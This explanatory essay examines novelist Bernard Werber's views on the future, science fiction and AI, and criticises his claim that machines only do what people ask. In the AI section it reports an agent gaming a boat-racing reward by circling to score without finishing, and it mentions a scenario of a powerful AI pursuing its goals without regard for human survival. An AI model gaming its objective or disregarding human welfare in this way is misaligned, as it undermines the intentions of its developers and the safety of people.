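South Korea accounts for a large share of Werber's sales on any of these counts. According to Park, he has sold more than 12.5 million copies there since the first Korean edition of *Les Fourmis* in 1993. That is more than half of 23 million and more than a third of 35 million. He was already popular there in 1998, when Frey reported that he walked around Korea with a bodyguard. Jhoo wrote that his books regularly outsell Korean fiction on the local best-seller lists, but named no list or year, and The Korea Times notes that it used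 generative AI to produce the article.

Werber's own explanation, which he gave Ivry for both Korea and Russia, is that the two countries had come out of dictatorship and had a new generation hoping for better times. He added that Jules Verne had prepared readers in Russia and Asia for French science fiction. The dates fit for Korea, which returned to direct presidential elections in 1987 and got its first civilian president in three decades the year *Les Fourmis* arrived there.

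Brazil, Chile and Poland also left dictatorship behind at about the same time, but Werber didn't claim a comparable following in any of them. Verne's popularity doesn't explain Werber's success specifically in Korea either, since Verne has had readers almost everywhere. A good translation and a publisher who kept promoting Werber after the first success could explain as much as politics does. Surveys of Korean readers might settle the question, but Werber offered Ivry only his own impression.

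## What does Werber say about humanity's future and AI?

Werber has given many of his views on the future at book events abroad. In 2013 he lectured at Kyung Hee University in Seoul on looking at humans from a different perspective. Tianjin University hosted a public dialogue between him and the Chinese writer Feng Jicai about literature and cultural heritage. These invitations tend to follow translations of his books. Post Wave published the ant trilogy in China in 2021, a year before he spoke at a festival for Chinese readers, and his Seoul lecture of June 2026 accompanied the Korean edition of *La Valse des âmes*. He answers his audiences, who know him as a novelist, with images and stories more than dates or figures.

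Werber told Ivry that he was neither a mystic nor a philosopher, only a newspaper reader trying to make sense of events. But in the same interview he compared people whom politicians manipulate through fear to sheep running from barking dogs, and said it was a writer's role "to see where the herd is going".

### The Tree of Possibilities

Werber pictures humanity's possible futures as the branches of a tree, which he calls the Tree of Possibilities (*L'Arbre des possibles*). In the novels, the idea belongs to the detective Isidore Katzenberg, according to the entry *Bernard Werber* in Risingshadow, a fantasy and science fiction database. Werber used the name for a story collection in 2002 and then for a website that gathered scenarios of the future. The website's aim, as quoted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, was to "research or imagine the possible futures for mankind".

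The stories in the collection are meant to interest readers, so unlike research, they don't have to explain what would bring a future about or how likely it is. LoveReading's *L'arbre des possibles*, a notice for the audiobook, mentions one future in which humans live in cages, one in which football is the best way to settle international disputes, and one in which society takes old people away once it decides they are too old.

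The last of these starts from a real problem, the cost of caring for an ageing population, and takes it to a cruel conclusion. The football story is more of a joke. El Salvador and Honduras went to war in 1969 within weeks of playing each other in World Cup qualifiers, though they fought mostly over land and migration.

A tree has an advantage over a single forecast because it reminds people that they still have choices. But if it has enough branches, one will match whatever happens, so no event can prove it wrong. It could help people decide what to do only if it also showed which decisions lead to which branch.

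### Does science fiction make countries inventive?

Werber gave his fullest account of technology in the EU-China International Literary Festival's interview *Science fiction is the laboratory of ideas*. The interview is undated, but it belongs to the festival's seventh edition, held online from 7 to 25 September 2022, according to *Science Fiction and Fantasy writers take centre stage* (2022), a notice from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The festival streamed his discussion with the Chinese science-fiction writer Fei Dao on the last day, so Werber was speaking about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

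Werber called science fiction "the laboratory of ideas", where new ideas appear and scientists can find inspiration. He argued that the more science-fiction writers a country has, the better its chance of becoming a powerhouse. As evidence, he said that countries with many such authors often have very advanced technology. He said that a country without science fiction lives in the past or keeps repeating old things in the present.

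Even if Werber is right about the pattern, it doesn't show which causes which. Rich industrial countries have laboratories, but also publishers, readers with free time, and new machines for novelists to write about. Technology may lead to science fiction, or wealth and schooling may lead to both. Finding out would require checking which came first in several countries, and he offered no such comparison.

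Some scientists have taken ideas from novels. The rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard credited Jules Verne and H. G. Wells, respectively, with sparking their interest in space. Werber went further and said that scientific discoveries had appeared first in science-fiction books. But Röntgen discovered X-rays and Fleming discovered penicillin after noticing something unexpected in the laboratory.

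The EU-China International Literary Festival's *From Ants to Robots* reports that Fei Dao, in a discussion with Werber, mentioned that Chinese readers had been able to read Verne in translation for about 120 years. China became a leading technological power long after those translations first appeared. Werber could reply that he meant a country's own writers, not translated ones, but then he would need to explain why imported ideas work less well than local ones.

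### Pessimism now, optimism later

Ivry asked Werber whether he was optimistic about 2016 and beyond. He answered that humanity takes three steps forward and then two back, which made him "pessimistic in the short term and optimistic in the long term".

Werber's metaphor of three steps forward and two back reflects his temperament more than it predicts the future. The steps always leave a gain of one, so progress is built into the metaphor. He also didn't say how long a step lasts, so a terrible decade would fit the pattern as well as a good one.

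Werber said that watching Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* made him understand that people live in permanent fear left over from prehistoric life. He expects that as humanity progresses, people will become far more relaxed, conquer the fear of death, and think before they act. This should make them harder for a dictator to frighten.

Werber bases his confidence mainly on groups that have lasted. He told Ivry that the Hebrew people had survived while Greek, Roman and Egyptian civilisations disappeared, and he credited the "scientific power" within Jewish teaching. At the festival he made a similar argument about ants, which he called a very ancient civilisation. He thinks that they have lasted because they always found solutions, and that a young civilisation like ours should therefore learn from them.

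Looking only at survivors is a poor way to learn what helps a group survive. Many extinct animals also lasted millions of years before they met a difficulty they couldn't cope with. Calling ants an ancient civilisation is also misleading, because ants are ancient as a family of species, while a colony with a single queen usually dies within a few decades.

### Hammers, fire and robots

Werber thinks that AI, like any technology, is neither good nor bad in itself and that its effects depend on how people choose to use it. In the interview with the EU-China International Literary Festival, he compared it to a hammer, which can build a house or smash a skull; fire, which can cook a meal or burn a house down; and nuclear power, which can generate electricity or go into a bomb. He concluded that science "will neither save nor kill us", and quoted Rabelais's line that science without conscience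 is only the ruin of the soul.

On AI, Werber said that behind the robots there are people who program them "to only do what people ask". In his view, machines will carry out a slaughter or help us build a better society, depending on which we program them to do. Because the outcome depends on what people want, he thinks the revolution humanity needs is psychological, a "revolution of mentalities".

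The nuclear example is weaker than the other two. The same hammer can be used for good or harm, but a power station and an atomic bomb are different machines, and a bomb has hardly any peaceful use. The physics behind them may be neutral, but engineers make much of the choice that Werber leaves to the user when they turn it into a particular device.

Werber also didn't sound neutral when he described what he expects. Apart from spaceships, he said, technology will give us more destructive bombs and computers that watch people more closely and push them to consume more. This need not contradict his theory, since he may expect people to choose badly. But if people keep making the same bad choices, some technologies may make those choices easier than others do.

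According to the festival's report of his discussion with Fei Dao, Werber said that technology "alone" will not save us. In the interview, he says without that qualification that he doesn't believe technology will save us. The difference may come from translation or editing. The milder version fits better with his hopes for machines that help build a better society.

Almost four years later, on 25 June 2026, he took the same position and used the same comparisons at the Seoul International Book Fair. Park paraphrased him as saying that AI is inherently neutral and, like fire or nuclear energy, can benefit or harm humanity depending on how people use it. Park's short paraphrase doesn't show whether he still thinks that machines do only what people ask.

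That premise was already doubtful when he stated it in 2022. Developers train modern AI systems, by rewarding results or by giving them huge numbers of examples, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. A system can therefore learn something its developers didn't intend, even if no one involved is malicious. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets. The researchers wanted it to win races, but it found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the course.

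Companies now give AI agents access to real software and networks, where an unintended shortcut can do harm, unlike a boat going round in circles. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), an article from The Conversation, examines the extreme case of a very powerful AI that pursues its goals with no regard for human survival, for example by turning the planet into paperclip factories. Werber's revolution of mentalities would not prevent this, because kind and sensible people could build such a machine by mistake.

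Werber is right that good intentions are necessary, though they are not enough. People still decide whether to build a system, what to train it for, and how much freedom to give it. His warning also applies to dangers that start with human intentions, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, another of the scenarios in Numerama. The article suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's effects on society, through unemployment, disinformation and division. This is close to Werber's fear of computers that watch people and make them consume.

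Fei Dao pointed out that what we call human civilisation still contains much that is savage. He asked what robots would learn if we passed it all on to them, and whether the result would be "a new civilization or a new form of barbarism." Werber thinks of a robot as something that carries out orders, whereas Fei Dao thinks of it as an heir. On this point, Fei Dao's view suits trained machines better, because a system that learns from human writing picks up habits that nobody deliberately put into it.

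### Leaving the Earth

Werber generally doubts technology, but he told the EU-China International Literary Festival that space colonisation is "the only place where technology will be decisive". He said the big questions now are whether we can colonise the Moon and Mars and then live beyond the solar system. He imagined an Earth no longer fit for life and compared the escape to Noah's Ark, as in *Le Papillon des étoiles*.

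Werber had told Ivry that the ark would carry 140,000 people. That is fewer than one in 50,000 of those alive today. The plan might save the species, but it would leave almost everyone behind. Werber didn't discuss who would choose the passengers.

Werber hopes that the emigrants will start over and "do better than our ancestors did". He gave no reason why they should, and in his own novel they go back to fighting during the voyage. A fast ship doesn't bring about a psychological revolution. Fei Dao reverses the order in the festival's report, saying that people should first get better at solving their internal problems and only then let science carry their civilisation into the wider universe. This follows more naturally from Werber's belief that minds matter more than machines.

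### Machines in Werber's stories and at his desk

Werber's best-known novels are not mainly about robots. Even *Troisième humanité* (2012), about the next stage of human evolution, focuses mostly on biology, judging by the summary in the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, the French defence ministry's digital library. In the novel, the palaeontologist Charles Wells finds human skeletons about 17 metres long beneath the Antarctic ice. His son David studies how humans are shrinking, and a research programme on the evolution of the species selects his project. Aurore Kammerer, an expert on the Amazons, helps carry out a wild experiment.

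Pythagoras, the cat with the USB socket in *Demain les chats*, is a better example of how Werber uses computers in a plot. His story is consistent with the view that technology is a neutral tool, since humans fitted the socket while experimenting on him and he uses it to educate himself. Bergeron quotes a line from the novel about how knowledge forces people to change their state of mind, even though nobody wants to question a limited view of the world. Werber similarly argued at the festival that information and machines achieve little until minds change.

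Werber also wrote a short story called "Les robots se cachent pour mourir" ("Robots Hide to Die"), which Agent Agitateur lists under 2014. The title adapts the French name of Colleen McCullough's *The Thorn Birds*, *Les oiseaux se cachent pour mourir*.

Werber told more than 200 readers in Guangzhou on 12 July 2026 that he sometimes uses AI to gather documents or structure his plots, Xinhua reported. He called it a good assistant, but said that the heart of a story and its emotional weight must come from the writer's own experience. Xinhua didn't report which system he uses or which books he used it for.

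Werber now uses AI to help with the plot and handles the emotion himself. This is a sensible division of labour but a slightly odd one for him, since most readers come to his novels for the plot and critics have usually thought emotion his weaker side.

### Spirits and past lives

Werber's spiritual beliefs help explain why he looks for a revolution in people's minds. In Seoul he said he had begun exploring yoga and Buddhist meditation at 13, and had come to believe there are two ways of living. In the materialistic one, according to Park, people find a job, earn money, build a family and repeat the cycle. In the spiritual one, they begin by asking why they were born and what only they can contribute. He presents this as a personal search for a vocation, not a shared doctrine.

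Ruperti reports that Werber describes his books as a "spiritualité laïque", or secular spirituality. She also quotes a text he wrote in support of INREES, the Institut de recherche sur les expériences extraordinaires, in which he says it is time to get past the usual division between "an official world and an irrational world". The journalist Stéphane Allix founded INREES in 2007 to study experiences such as apparent contact with the dead, and Werber is reportedly a member of its support committee.

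That could mean that researchers can study near-death experiences carefully without deciding in advance what causes them, as some already do. But if Werber means that untested claims deserve the same standing as tested ones, he is asking readers to give up their best way of telling true claims from false ones. He also said in Seoul that enlightenment and obscurantism have been in conflict throughout history, and anyone who wants enlightenment to win needs a way to recognise false claims.

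Werber is more careful about some beliefs than others. He admits that he cannot verify what the psychic told him about his past lives. He was also conditional about rebirth when he told Ivry that "if reincarnation exists", people who abuse matter might face consequences in another life. But he also told Ivry, "I believe that we are spirits incarnated in matter", with no such condition. In Seoul, he said that work no longer feels exhausting once people fully develop their gift. Anyone can check that claim against ordinary life, and many musicians and nurses who love their work but find it tiring would disagree.

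Werber brings these private beliefs to his readers through regressive hypnosis, which Le Quotidien du médecin listed among the sources of his fiction. A vivid scene works equally well in a novel whether it is a memory or an invention. But Bergeron notes that at the end of *La Boîte de Pandore*, Werber invites readers to write down memories of their own past lives. Hypnosis can make people more confident in false memories, so a reader who tries hypnosis may become sure of something that never happened.
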